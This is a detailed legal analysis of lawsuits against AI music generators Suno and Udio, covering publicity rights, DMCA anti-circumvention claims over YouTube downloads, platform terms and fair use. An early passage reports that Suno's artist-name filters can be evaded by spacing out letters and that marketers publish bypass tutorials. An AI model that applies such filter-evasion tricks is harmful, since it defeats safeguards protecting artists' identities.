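Many US states recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. On 31 August 2026, the singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other musicians sued Suno in Boston under such laws. Their proposed class action has 17 counts and no copyright claim, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*.

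In their *Class Action Complaint*, Isbell, Lowery and colleagues (2026) allege that Suno trained on recordings paired with the musicians' names. As a result, they argue, users can now call up a musician's identity by entering the name. When they entered only "Buddy guy", Suno produced electric Chicago blues with vocals that they say resemble Guy's. Entering only "The Chicks" produced country-pop with a fiddle and layered female harmonies, and they then used Suno's voice-saving feature to make the same voices sing a Ford jingle.

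Suno says it has filters against such prompts. The musicians say that the filters miss many names and that a user can get past them by typing "t o m w a i t s". They also allege that marketers who earn commission from Suno publish tutorials on getting around the filters.

The musicians' central allegation is that Suno trained its model on recordings paired with artist names. Suno has said that "we intentionally do not use artist names as a category of training metadata". The musicians have no direct evidence of what the captions contain, so they plead the allegation "on information and belief", meaning that they think it is true but can't yet prove it. By their own account, the captions could have come from scraped metadata or from an audio model's descriptions, and the descriptions would probably contain few names.

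Their examples don't settle the matter either. Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, reports that Suno says it translates a name into style tags, so "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". A language model trained on text about the band could do this even if the music model had never been trained on the name. The same may be true of the most striking example, in which "Michael Jackson", typed with spaces between the letters, led to two songs titled "Glovebox Moonwalk". The glove and the moonwalk appear in the title, lyrics and picture, all of which a system could produce without learning to connect the name with Jackson's voice.

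A close vocal resemblance would be better evidence. Someone could generate one set of songs from an artist's name and another from the tags that replace it, then measure which set sounds more like the artist. Suno's training captions would settle the question more directly, if the court orders the company to hand them over.

In early November, Suno asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the First Amendment protects the use of a musician's name to describe a sound, as when a producer asks for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe". It also argued that state law can't protect artistic style because Congress chose not to. Isbell and his colleagues say they are claiming only their names and identities, not a style or genre. Identity and style are hard to separate in practice, because country twang and fingerpicked guitar help make Isbell recognisable but are also common in the genre.

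The musicians cite *White v. Samsung* (1992) to show that an imperfect imitation can still exploit someone's identity. Samsung had run an advertisement with a robot in a wig and dress beside a game board like the one on the television show *Wheel of Fortune*. The appeals court accepted that this could exploit the identity of the show's Vanna White, although the advertisement didn't use her name and nobody would have mistaken the robot for a person.

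A second group of claims concerns voice data. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. The musicians allege that Suno stored measurements of singers' pitch, breath and other vocal features. Any codec has to preserve much of this information to rebuild the recording. But the musicians define a voiceprint as something that can identify a person, and they rely partly on the alleged link between names and audio to show that Suno's data can do so. Proof that Suno kept names out of its captions would therefore weaken this claim too. Woulard's group brought voiceprint and publicity claims in Illinois in October 2025, alongside its copyright claims.

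Sixteen more plaintiffs, including The Chicks, have since joined Isbell's suit (Costa, 2026, *The Chicks Join Jason Isbell's Class Action Against Suno*). Among them are the estates of the salsa bandleader Willie Colón and the soul singer Sam Moore (Houghton, 2026, *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal*). Suno had argued that the original four plaintiffs couldn't represent dead artists or sue in states where they didn't live.

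The amended complaint, filed on 24 November, also covers version 6, which Suno says it trained only on licensed music. The plaintiffs allege that entering "Willie Colón" still produces trombone salsa, in one case with the name in the lyrics. Style tags could explain the trombones but not the name in the lyrics. The plaintiffs also argue that a record company's licence covers the recording but not the performer's identity. Suno's agreement with Warner gives this argument some support, since it lets artists choose whether to allow the use of their names and voices in new AI-generated music.

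Judge Angel Kelley denied Suno's motion to dismiss the day after the plaintiffs filed a new complaint. The denial seems to have been procedural, because the motion challenged the complaint they had just replaced, and Suno can still challenge the new one. Houghton, however, treats the denial as a sign of the case's strength.

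## Whether downloading a stream breaks anti-circumvention law

The record companies first accused Suno only of copying their recordings. After Suno disclosed that it had used YT-DLP to download files from YouTube, they asked to add a claim that it had bypassed a technical protection to access them, which section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids.

Bypassing a protection and infringing copyright are separate wrongs, each with its own damages. Suno could therefore win on fair use, the US defence that permits some unlicensed copying, and still be liable for bypassing a protection to get the recordings.

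### What section 1201 forbids

Congress passed the Act in 1998, when it feared that perfect digital copies would overwhelm ordinary copyright enforcement. Section 1201 covers access controls, which govern who can reach a work or how, and copy controls, which hinder copying. The rules for them differ:

| Protection | Bypassing it | Supplying tools to bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Forbidden | Forbidden |
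| Copy control | Not forbidden | Forbidden |

The labels accuse Suno and Udio of using a download tool, not supplying one. If YouTube's protection is only a copy control, neither company violated section 1201 by defeating it, though their copies could still infringe copyright.

For example, a password required to open an e-book is an access control, while software that stops a reader from copying an e-book already on the device is a copy control.

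Lawyers disagree about why Congress did not ban the act of bypassing a copy control. Suno and Udio say Congress wanted to leave room for fair use. The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the labels' trade body, cites a 1998 Senate report to argue that such a ban would have added little because copyright law already banned unauthorised copying, whereas no law had yet banned bypassing an access control. Both explanations could be partly right. The RIAA concedes in its *Appellee's Response to Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025) that Congress discussed fair use while drafting the section.

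Under the statute, to "circumvent" a measure is to "descramble a scrambled work", decrypt an encrypted one, or otherwise "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure "effectively controls access to a work" if it ordinarily requires people to apply "information, or a process or a treatment", with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work.

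A weak protection can still "effectively" control access. The RIAA cites an early DVD case, *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2000), in which a New York court asked whether the measure's function was to control access, regardless of its strength. Courts have accepted passwords and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, as effective measures.

### How the rolling cipher works

The labels say YouTube encrypts the address of each media file with its rolling cipher, but they don't explain how the player gets from the page to the file.

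A separate lawsuit has more detail. Yout, a website that lets people save audio and video from YouTube, described the process in its own complaint. As the RIAA summarises it, playback starts like this:

1. A browser opens the page, and YouTube sends it a program in JavaScript, the language that web pages use.
2. The browser runs the program and works out a "signature value".
3. The browser sends this value back to YouTube, and the stream begins.

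Viewers don't notice these steps and don't need a password. Yout says any software that can run JavaScript, not just a browser, can complete them.

A download tool could therefore follow the same steps and save the audio instead of playing it. It could also alter the request to get the file in a way YouTube's player never would. YT-DLP's public code has for years included a small interpreter for running YouTube's scripts, which seems closer to following the steps than to altering the request. It is harder to say whether following the steps to save the audio is lawful, because YouTube may have intended them only for its own player.

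### Judge Saylor's order in the Suno case

Suno opposed the new claim as futile. It argued that anyone can stream music on YouTube for free, so the cipher does not block access to the recordings and only makes them harder to copy. The labels replied that YouTube offers one authorised way to reach a recording, through its player, and that Suno bypassed it.

On 18 August 2026, Saylor allowed the labels to add the claim. Neither the Supreme Court nor the First Circuit, the appeals court above him, had interpreted the relevant words, so he drew three principles from cases elsewhere.

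Saylor started with a case about DVDs, *Disney v. VidAngel* (2017). Film studios had encrypted their discs and given the keys only to licensed makers of disc players. VidAngel bought discs, decrypted them with other software and copied the films. It argued that the encryption wasn't an access control, because VidAngel could have watched the same films on a licensed player. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected this argument because permission to decrypt a disc in one way didn't extend to other ways. Saylor concluded that a measure can control access even though many people get through it in the authorised way.

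A measure doesn't control access, however, if it leaves another route open. Lexmark's printers ran an electronic check on each toner cartridge to shut out rival brands, and the company claimed that the check controlled access to the printer's software. But anyone who bought a printer could read that software from its memory without encountering the check. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), the appeals court compared this to a house with a lock on the back door and none on the front.

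Saylor cited two later cases in which the access controls had the same flaw. World of Warcraft's maker controlled access to the game while a player was connected to its server, but buyers could open the graphics and sounds stored on their own computers. In a dispute over oil-drilling software, one way into a database required a USB dongle, but an ordinary database program could open it without the dongle.

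Saylor's remaining principle is that Section 1201 doesn't cover someone who uses the authorised process without being entitled to. It came from *I.M.S. v. Berkshire* (2004), in which a company entered a competitor's website with someone else's password. The court held that the company had acted without permission but hadn't bypassed the technology, since the password check worked as it should.

Applying these cases to YouTube, Saylor wrote that the answer depends on whether viewers ordinarily go through an authorised process to reach the recording, even though streaming is free. The labels hadn't explained how YouTube's player works, but he thought it reasonable to infer that the player must unscramble the hidden address before it can play the file.

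He also tested Suno's argument with a hypothetical in which the film studios had given away a licensed player with every disc. On Suno's reasoning, the encryption would then stop being an access control, even though it worked just as before. The analogy of the unlocked front door did not help Suno either, because nobody had suggested a way to reach the recordings without YouTube's player, and if the player itself goes through the cipher, access through the player is controlled too.

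The DVD comparison works well for price but less well for keys. The studios gave keys only to licensed manufacturers, whereas YouTube, if Yout is right, sends the means of calculating the signature to any program that requests it. That would make YT-DLP look more like the borrowed password than like VidAngel's software. The labels could answer that YouTube sends its script so that people can watch videos, and that running it to extract a file is a different process. The outcome may well depend on how narrowly a court defines the authorised process.

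Saylor left this to later evidence on how the tools work and what technical measures a viewer goes through when playing a video normally. Both sides will need engineers to testify about YouTube's system and the versions of the tools Suno used, because YouTube has changed its protections over the years.

The labels will also have to connect the claim to particular recordings. A claim about bypassing YouTube's cipher doesn't cover files that Suno took from other sites, and Suno hasn't said how many of its recordings came from YouTube.

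### The Udio ruling and other YouTube cases

On 15 April 2026, four months before Saylor's order, Hellerstein refused to dismiss the same claim against Udio. The labels argued that one measure can control both access and copying, and compared YouTube with DVDs. Udio replied that the two technologies work differently. Hellerstein couldn't tell from the complaint whether the difference mattered, but he held that the claim was plausible and told Udio it could raise its arguments again once there was evidence.

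Two days after his order in the labels' case, Saylor ruled on a proposed class action against Suno by country singer Tony Justice and companies that own his music. Saylor let their section 1201 claim go ahead and pointed to the reasoning in his earlier order, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno*. The second ruling therefore adds little independent support to the first.

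In all three rulings, the judges assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true and decided only that the claims may proceed. Neither judge has found that the rolling cipher is an access control or that Suno or Udio bypassed it.

News reports sometimes treat a decision to let a claim proceed as a ruling on its merits. In January 2026, Virginia DeMarchi, a magistrate judge in California, let a similar claim proceed in *Cordova v. Huneault*, a dispute between two YouTube creators over clips used in reaction videos. Slashdot's *Court Rules That Ripping YouTube Clips Can Violate the DMCA* presents the decision as a finding that the cipher "qualifies as an access control measure", but Copyhype's *Friday's Endnotes* (2026) quotes DeMarchi as saying that Cordova had "adequately pled" this.

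Video creators have brought similar suits against companies that train video generators, and these have also survived early challenges:

- Snap lost its attempt to end one in August 2026, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026) reports.
- In October, a California judge found it plausible that TikTok's owner had bypassed at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
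- A week later another judge let a suit against Apple continue (MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026)).
- In New York, a judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action against a video-generation company (Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*).

A California court is due to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 17 December 2026. Ted Entertainment (2026), the company behind the h3h3 Productions channel, argues in its opposition that permission to stream a video is not permission to obtain the underlying file.

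There are many of these rulings, but they share a weakness as evidence. Each plaintiff describes the cipher in the way most likely to satisfy the statute, and the judge has to accept that description for now. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims*, a survey of scraping cases, notes that courts have accepted allegations about the rolling cipher but left the final decision for later.

### The Yout appeal

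Yout's lawsuit against the RIAA, which predates Suno, is the case most likely to produce an appeals court ruling on this question. The RIAA had sent Google notices that led to the removal of many links to Yout from search results and cut the site's advertising income, Van der Sar (2025) reports in *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube's Alleged Copyright Barriers*. Yout sued in 2020, seeking damages and a declaration that its software doesn't violate section 1201, according to the US District Court for the District of Connecticut's *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*.

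Judge Stefan Underhill dismissed Yout's case in 2022. He reasoned that "controls access" has a broader meaning than "prevents access", and may include measures that limit a user's freedom to reach and download stored files. Because Yout was the plaintiff, Underhill had to accept its description of YouTube, including its statement that the videos are not encrypted. Yout lost even on its own description, so in that respect the ruling is better for the labels than their later wins against Suno and Udio, where the judges worked from the labels' description.

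The ruling may have a technical weakness, though. Chambers explains that Yout's tool changes a part of the web address marked "range=", and that the court inferred this was the signature value needed to start a stream. In web programming, a range normally specifies which part of a file to send, while a signature shows that the request is valid, so Underhill may have confused the two. Yout's lawyer told the appeals court in February 2024 that the case "calls out for expert witnesses", Courthouse News reported, and this seems like a question they could answer.

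In a brief supporting Yout, *Yout amicus* (2023), GitHub asks how YouTube can have an access control when its videos are open to the public. GitHub had earlier taken down the YT-DL code after a complaint, then restored it after learning more about how the tool works.

Suno and Udio filed a joint amicus brief in Yout's case on 10 October 2025, more than a year and a half after the oral argument (*Brief for Amici Curiae Suno, Inc. and Uncharted Labs, Inc*, 2025). On the same day, Udio moved to dismiss the labels' claim in New York (*Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant Uncharted Labs, Inc.'s Motion*, 2025). Both companies had an interest in Yout's case because the labels were accusing them of stream ripping, as Music Business Worldwide's *Facing stream-ripping allegations from labels, Suno, Udio weigh in on separate case* explains. The brief's cover says that it supports neither party,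 but its argument helps Yout. The court accepted the brief and invited both sides to respond, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2025), a blog that follows AI copyright cases.

Suno and Udio argue that an access control has to "prevent the public from viewing that content". Otherwise, they say, almost any copy control would also be an access control, since copying a work always involves accessing it in some form. The law would then in effect ban circumventing copy controls, a ban Congress chose not to enact.

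The RIAA replies that "controls" doesn't mean "prevents", so an owner who lets people listen on set terms is still controlling access. It also relies on the distinction in copyright law between a work and a performance of it. The RIAA says that someone who streams a song receives a performance, while the work itself stays in a file on YouTube's servers, and that Yout gives its users this file.

The point about "controls" is persuasive, since a cinema controls access by selling tickets. The distinction between file and performance is harder to accept. In everyday language, someone who listens to a whole song on YouTube has had access to it. The player also has to receive the song's audio data to play it, so performance and file are harder to separate in practice than in the statute. Saylor didn't need this argument, because he focused on how people reach a recording.

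The RIAA's reading would also limit copy controls mostly to protecting files that a user already holds, such as a downloaded e-book. On a streaming service, nearly every barrier to downloading would count as an access control. The reading may be correct, but Suno and Udio have a point that it would make the lack of a ban on bypassing copy controls matter much less.

Yout (2025) agrees with them and adds that Underhill invented a fact. He seems to have assumed that YouTube keeps separate files for streaming and downloading, though nobody had alleged this. Yout also says that anyone with a browser can see a video file's address with one click. If so, YouTube hides the address less thoroughly than the labels suggest, though seeing it doesn't prove that a person can use it without a valid signature.

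Yout's best recent case is *Emmerich Newspapers v. Particle Media* (2025), about a news app that copied articles from newspaper websites. The newspapers couldn't show that the app's software had taken anything beyond what the public could already access. They argued instead that the app broke section 1201 by removing the paywall code from its saved copies. The court rejected this argument because the section covers gaining access to a work, not what someone does with it afterward. The case helps Yout only if its tool gets the audio without bypassing anything, which is the point in dispute.

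Yout also relies on computer hacking cases. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that a public web page has no barrier to break through. This fits the common view of YouTube as open to anyone, but the hacking statute prohibits access "without authorization", while section 1201 has its own definition of an access control. A court could accept the reasoning about public pages and still find that the cipher meets that definition.

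In 2026, Yout also invoked *Cox v. Sony*, in which the Supreme Court had just narrowed internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Yout suggested that the ruling's discussion of services with lawful uses might help its case too. The RIAA answered that section 1201 is a separate statute under which a tool with lawful uses can still be illegal, as TorrentFreak's *Yout.com Hopes Supreme Court's Cox Ruling Helps Its Case; RIAA Disagrees* reports.

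The Second Circuit had not ruled by early December 2026, almost three years after the oral argument. A ruling would bind Hellerstein, whose New York court is in that circuit, and he has said that the parties may bring it to him. Saylor sits in another circuit and could disagree.

The appeals court could also decide the case without settling Suno's and Udio's problem. Yout supplies a download tool, and section 1201 forbids supplying tools that defeat either kind of protection. The court could therefore rule against Yout even if it concludes that the cipher is only a copy control. That ruling would help Suno and Udio, who are accused only of using a tool.

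### Ignoring robots.txt

Many websites publish a text file called robots.txt that lists the pages that automated programs should avoid. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI violated section 1201 by ignoring such files. In December 2025, a New York court dismissed the claim, ruling that robots.txt isn't a technological protection measure under the Act and that OpenAI hadn't circumvented anything (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*).

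A program that ignores robots.txt receives the page just as if the file didn't exist, without having to enter a code or unscramble an address. The file is only a request to keep out, while section 1201 protects technical barriers, including weak ones.

YouTube's cipher restricts access more than a sign would, because a program that ignores it can't get the stream. But it may restrict access less than a CAPTCHA, which is designed to distinguish people from bots. According to Yout, any program that can run the cipher's script can get the stream.

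Reddit sued SerpApi, which collects search results, and the AI search company Perplexity over Reddit posts taken from Google's results. In 2026, a judge largely allowed the case to proceed, holding that CAPTCHAs and bot detection can be access controls even though people can read the same posts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). This reasoning is a problem for Suno and Udio, whose main argument is that everyone can hear the music for free.

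Yet a different judge had dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi in July, while allowing Google to try again. Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects to both lawsuits as attempts to put toll booths on the open web. The objection has some force, because if any obstacle to automated collection counts as an access control, a website could use section 1201 to restrict public material it doesn't own. Reddit's users, for example, hold the copyright in their posts.

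### Whether fair use is a defence

If the cipher is an access control and Suno bypassed it, the statute's wording suggests that Suno would be liable for circumvention even if a court decides that training a music generator is fair use. Section 1201 says it doesn't affect "defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use". This preserves fair use as a defence to infringement but doesn't make it a defence to circumvention.

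*VidAngel* supports the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit treated decrypting a disc and copying the film as two violations, and said that circumvention doesn't necessarily involve infringement. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit wrote that fair use has never guaranteed access to a work in the user's preferred format. By that logic, fair use wouldn't entitle Suno and Udio to an audio file just because a stream is inconvenient for training. But *Corley* was about supplying software to decrypt DVDs, so the court didn't decide whether someone who bypasses a control for a lawful purpose is liable.

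Loeb & Loeb note that appeals courts disagree about whether a section 1201 claim requires a link to infringement. The Federal Circuit required one in *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), where a company had sold a universal remote for garage doors. The court thought Congress couldn't have meant to punish people for using software in a way that copyright law allows. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in the World of Warcraft case. The appeals court that reviews Saylor's rulings hasn't decided the question, so Suno can still argue in Massachusetts that section 1201 doesn't cover downloading for fair use.

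The RIAA says Suno and Udio should use the exemptions Congress provided. The statute has permanent exemptions for activities such as security testing and encryption research. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can also exempt groups of users whose lawful uses the ban on circumvention would harm. The U.S. Copyright Office has opposed a general exemption for every lawful use.

These exemptions are little help to a company that has already downloaded its training data, and an exemption granted now would not excuse earlier downloads. They are more useful to universities. Since 2021, one has let some academic researchers bypass protections on films and e-books for text and data mining. It doesn't cover sound recordings, so an American team that wanted to repeat Moûsai's procedure could not rely on it.

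Section 1201 is open to a reasonable policy objection. Two developers could train identical models on identical songs, one from purchased CDs and the other from YouTube streams, and only the second would face a section 1201 claim, though the difference has little to do with how the model affects musicians' income. On the other hand, the developer with the CDs has at least paid for a copy of each recording, and Congress wrote section 1201 so that copyright owners would be willing to offer their work online without handing out files.

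### What the platforms' terms add

A download that doesn't violate section 1201 can still breach a contract, since YouTube's terms forbid downloading without permission and Spotify's allow only personal, non-commercial use. A team that chooses songs on Spotify and gets the audio from YouTube, as Moûsai's did, may have to consider both contracts.

To enforce its terms, YouTube or Spotify must first show that the downloader agreed to them. This is easy if someone clicked a button to open an account, but harder if a program fetched videos without logging in, because US courts usually ask whether the user had fair notice of the terms and did something to accept them. A company with many engineers would struggle to claim that it didn't know YouTube had terms.

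Record companies and musicians are not parties to the agreement between YouTube and a downloader, and US law generally lets an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give it that right. The labels cite YouTube's terms in their complaint against Udio, but they are suing for copyright infringement and circumvention, not for breach of those terms.

Breaking the terms isn't circumvention either. The company that borrowed a password in *I.M.S.* had no permission to use the website, but it didn't violate section 1201. YouTube's rules may help show what the authorised process is, but the labels must also prove that Suno or Udio got around the technology.

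Copyright law overrides some state-law claims that are really about copying, even when a platform sues in its own name. In 2024, a California judge dismissed contract claims that X, formerly Twitter, had brought against Bright Data for scraping public posts, because X was trying to control the copying of material that mostly belonged to its users. YouTube could face the same objection over music that belongs to labels. Sookman explains that Ziff Davis's state-law claim against OpenAI failed for a similar reason. A platform has a better chance of enforcing a rule that protects something of its own, such as a ban on overloading its servers.

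Contract claims sometimes succeed. LinkedIn fared poorly against hiQ under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but a district judge later ruled that hiQ's scraping had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

The terms can also protect people who use YouTube's features as intended. A New York court held that YouTube's terms permitted a website to embed an interview with the rapper Melle Mel, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Richardson v. Townsquare Media, Inc*. An embedded video still plays from YouTube, so its owner can take it down, but the owner can't do that with a saved file.

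## Whether training on the recordings is fair use in the United States

Circumvention and contract claims concern how Suno and Udio obtained the recordings. Copyright infringement is a larger question because it covers the copying itself. Both companies admit taking audio from YouTube for training and say this was fair use. No US court has yet ruled on that defence for a music generator. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) describes the law on AI training in general as unsettled too.

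Section 107 of the Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user took
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value

The Act has no scoring system. Purpose and market effect usually matter most, and the party that claims fair use has to prove it.

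### The rulings both sides rely on

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, and so was scanning the ones Anthropic had bought, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The claims over that library moved toward trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reported.

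Alsup also rejected market dilution, the theory that large numbers of generated works harm the market for human works even when none of them copies a human work. He wrote that copyright law does not exist "to protect authors against competition", and compared training a model with teaching schoolchildren to write, which also produces competing works.

Two days later, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* but took nearly the opposite view of dilution. He found Meta's training highly transformative, meaning it gave the books a new purpose. The thirteen authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, and they had no evidence of it, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026). Chhabria thought better-prepared plaintiffs would often win with a dilution argument. He rejected the comparison with schoolchildren because no pupil can turn out countless competing books. Contreras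 (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises his view as "usually not fair use", with Meta winning because of "poor lawyering". Chhabria's remarks on dilution didn't decide the case, so other judges are free to ignore them.

Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books. A court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. Anthropic had already won on training and was paying over the pirated copies, so the settlement is poor evidence that training is unlawful. It does show that a company can pay heavily for how it gets its data. Weeks after Anthropic agreed to settle, the labels first asked to add the stream-ripping claim against Suno, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*.

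The first appeals court ruling on AI training and fair use came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal research service whose editors write headnotes, short summaries of points in court opinions. Ross trained a competing search tool on material derived from those headnotes. The trial judge, Bibas, rejected Ross's fair use defence after revising his own earlier decision (*Memorandum Opinion*, 2025). The Third Circuit affirmed (Law360, *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*).

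Commentators disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that it should worry generative AI defendants (*Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice. But the court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*) and stressed that it did not involve generative AI (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*). Saylor and Hellerstein sit in other circuits, so they don't have to follow the ruling.

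### A hidden copy and a competing product

On the purpose of the use, the labels argue that Suno copied recordings to sell songs that reach the same listeners, for the same reasons, as the originals. Their 2024 complaint adds that fair use exists to encourage human expression, and that Suno's machine-made songs are not human expression.

Suno says any copying took place in a back-end process, invisible to the public, to make a new product, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026). Nobody listens to the training files. Suno says its program derives statistical insights from them, and the user gets a new song.

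Courts have excused hidden copying before. The game maker Accolade copied Sega's code to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ruled this fair use because Accolade needed the copies to reach functional parts of the code that copyright doesn't protect. Google also won a fair use case in 2015 over scanning whole books for a search engine that showed only snippets.

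These cases support Suno's general point that a copy can be lawful because of what it leads to. But keeping the copy hidden does little by itself to make it lawful, since copyright covers reproduction whether or not anyone sees the copy. Ross's copying was hidden too. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) describes how lawyers typed in questions and got back passages from court opinions. Ross still lost, and its competition with Westlaw weighed against it on both purpose and market effect.

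The U.S. Copyright Office drew a similar line in its May 2025 report. It doubted that using sound recordings to train a model that generates similar recordings is transformative. Such training does more than remove a technical barrier to competition, which is what copying code to make new games run on a console does. The Office placed other kinds of training on a spectrum, with non-commercial research near the favourable end.

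Judges don't have to follow the report, which the Copyright Office released only in a pre-publication version. President Trump dismissed the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, a day after the release, and she challenged the dismissal in court (Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026)). Still, the passage on sound recordings is one of the few official US statements that directly address a music generator's situation.

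The Supreme Court has also made it harder to defend a commercial use that serves the same purpose as the original. In *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023), it ruled against licensing Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince to a magazine, because the portrait served the same purpose as the photograph it was based on. In *Romanova v. Amilus*, which Debevoise discusses, the Second Circuit has since stressed that the copier needs a good justification, and noted that in its examples of fair use the new work did not substitute for the original. That ruling binds Hellerstein, so it matters more for Udio than for Suno.

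The book rulings help Suno less than they help developers of general-purpose models. A consensus is forming that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Trends for 2026 Copyright Litigation* (2026). Claude can write code, summarise a contract or plan a trip, so much of its work has nothing to do with replacing novels. Suno's product makes songs, the same kind of work it was trained on. Still, some of those songs are ones no record company sells, such as a private joke set to music for a friend's birthday.

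Saylor could reasonably find training a music generator somewhat transformative, but less so than training Claude or Llama, Meta's language model. Chhabria demanded decisive proof of market harm from the authors because Meta's use was so transformative, and the labels should need less proof if the use is less transformative.

### Creative works, copied whole

Suno has not yet filed its main fair use brief, so some of its likely replies on the nature of the works and the amount copied have to be inferred from earlier cases it can cite.

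The nature of the copyrighted work favors the labels, because copyright protects creative works more strongly than factual ones and their recordings are creative. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* notes that Ross won this factor in the trial court, where the works were legal summaries. Suno can hardly make the same argument about pop songs. It can argue that the labels had already published the recordings and that it wanted only their general patterns, such as how a verse leads into a chorus. But this factor rarely decides a case. Anthropic and Meta both won despite copying novels and other creative books.

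The labels can argue that Suno took too much because it copied whole songs. Suno can answer that a model needs complete songs to learn how they develop, and that the relevant amount is how much of them reaches the public. Courts accepted that argument from Google, which copied whole books but showed only snippets, and from Anthropic and Meta.

The Google Books reasoning probably carries over to music, but the labels can ask why Suno needed full songs when MusicLM trained on excerpts of up to 30 seconds. Suno might reply that its product generates whole tracks with an introduction and an ending. Experts could test whether this requires full songs by comparing a model trained on excerpts with one trained on complete songs. If Suno's model reproduces recognisable parts of recordings, though, the comparison with Google's snippets is much weaker.

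### Market harm: copied songs, lost licences and dilution

Market harm would be clearest if a generated track copied a recording closely enough to replace it. Music Business Worldwide reports that the labels say they aren't currently alleging infringing outputs, though that could change if discovery shows that Suno's songs "directly or indirectly recapture portions" of their recordings. For now, they therefore need to show another kind of harm.

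Copyright owners can argue that they would lose licence fees, because developers would have little reason to pay if Suno may train for free. Judges Alsup and Chhabria rejected this argument in cases about books. Chhabria considered it circular, because every fair use costs the owner a fee if one assumes the owner had a right to charge for it.

The argument is stronger for music owners, because companies already pay to train on their catalogues. The U.S. Copyright Office said that unlicensed use should count against a developer where licensing markets can meet the developer's needs. Bibas also considered the potential market for AI training data, according to Ohio State University Libraries' comparison of the three cases. Mills goes further and reads the Third Circuit as ruling out fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. That reading is hard to reconcile with the court's insistence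 that it was deciding an ordinary case that didn't involve generative AI.

The music deals aren't perfect evidence either. Warner licensed Suno while settling a lawsuit, so part of the price may have been for ending the case. A licensing market for the largest catalogues also doesn't show that a developer could have licensed the millions of smaller ones.

Dilution is a more promising argument for music than for books because of how streaming services pay. A typical service pools its subscription revenue and divides it among rights holders by their share of streams. If the pool is $100 million and generated songs get 0.5 percent of streams, their uploaders receive $500,000 that would otherwise have gone to other rights holders. Because subscribers pay a flat fee, this happens even if nobody listens to fewer songs made by people. The labels warned in their 2024 complaint that Suno's output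 would "substantially dilute the royalty pools".

In March 2026, Universal's chief digital officer, Michael Nash, undercut that warning by telling investors that the company saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. He said that about 60,000 AI tracks were reaching services every day but made up less than 0.5 percent of organic listening. National Law Review's *Universal Music Group May Have Admitted "Dilution" Theory in Copyright Infringement Case* (2026), written by Chamber of Progress, a trade group for technology companies, argues that these remarks leave the labels' theory baseless.

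Suno's lawyer read the comments into the court record. Universal's lawyers called them irrelevant and asked Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson to stop Suno from seeking the data behind them, but he refused.

The labels now cite the streaming service Deezer, which reported that AI tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). This doesn't contradict Nash, since a service can receive many songs that almost nobody plays, and plays matter more than uploads for royalties.

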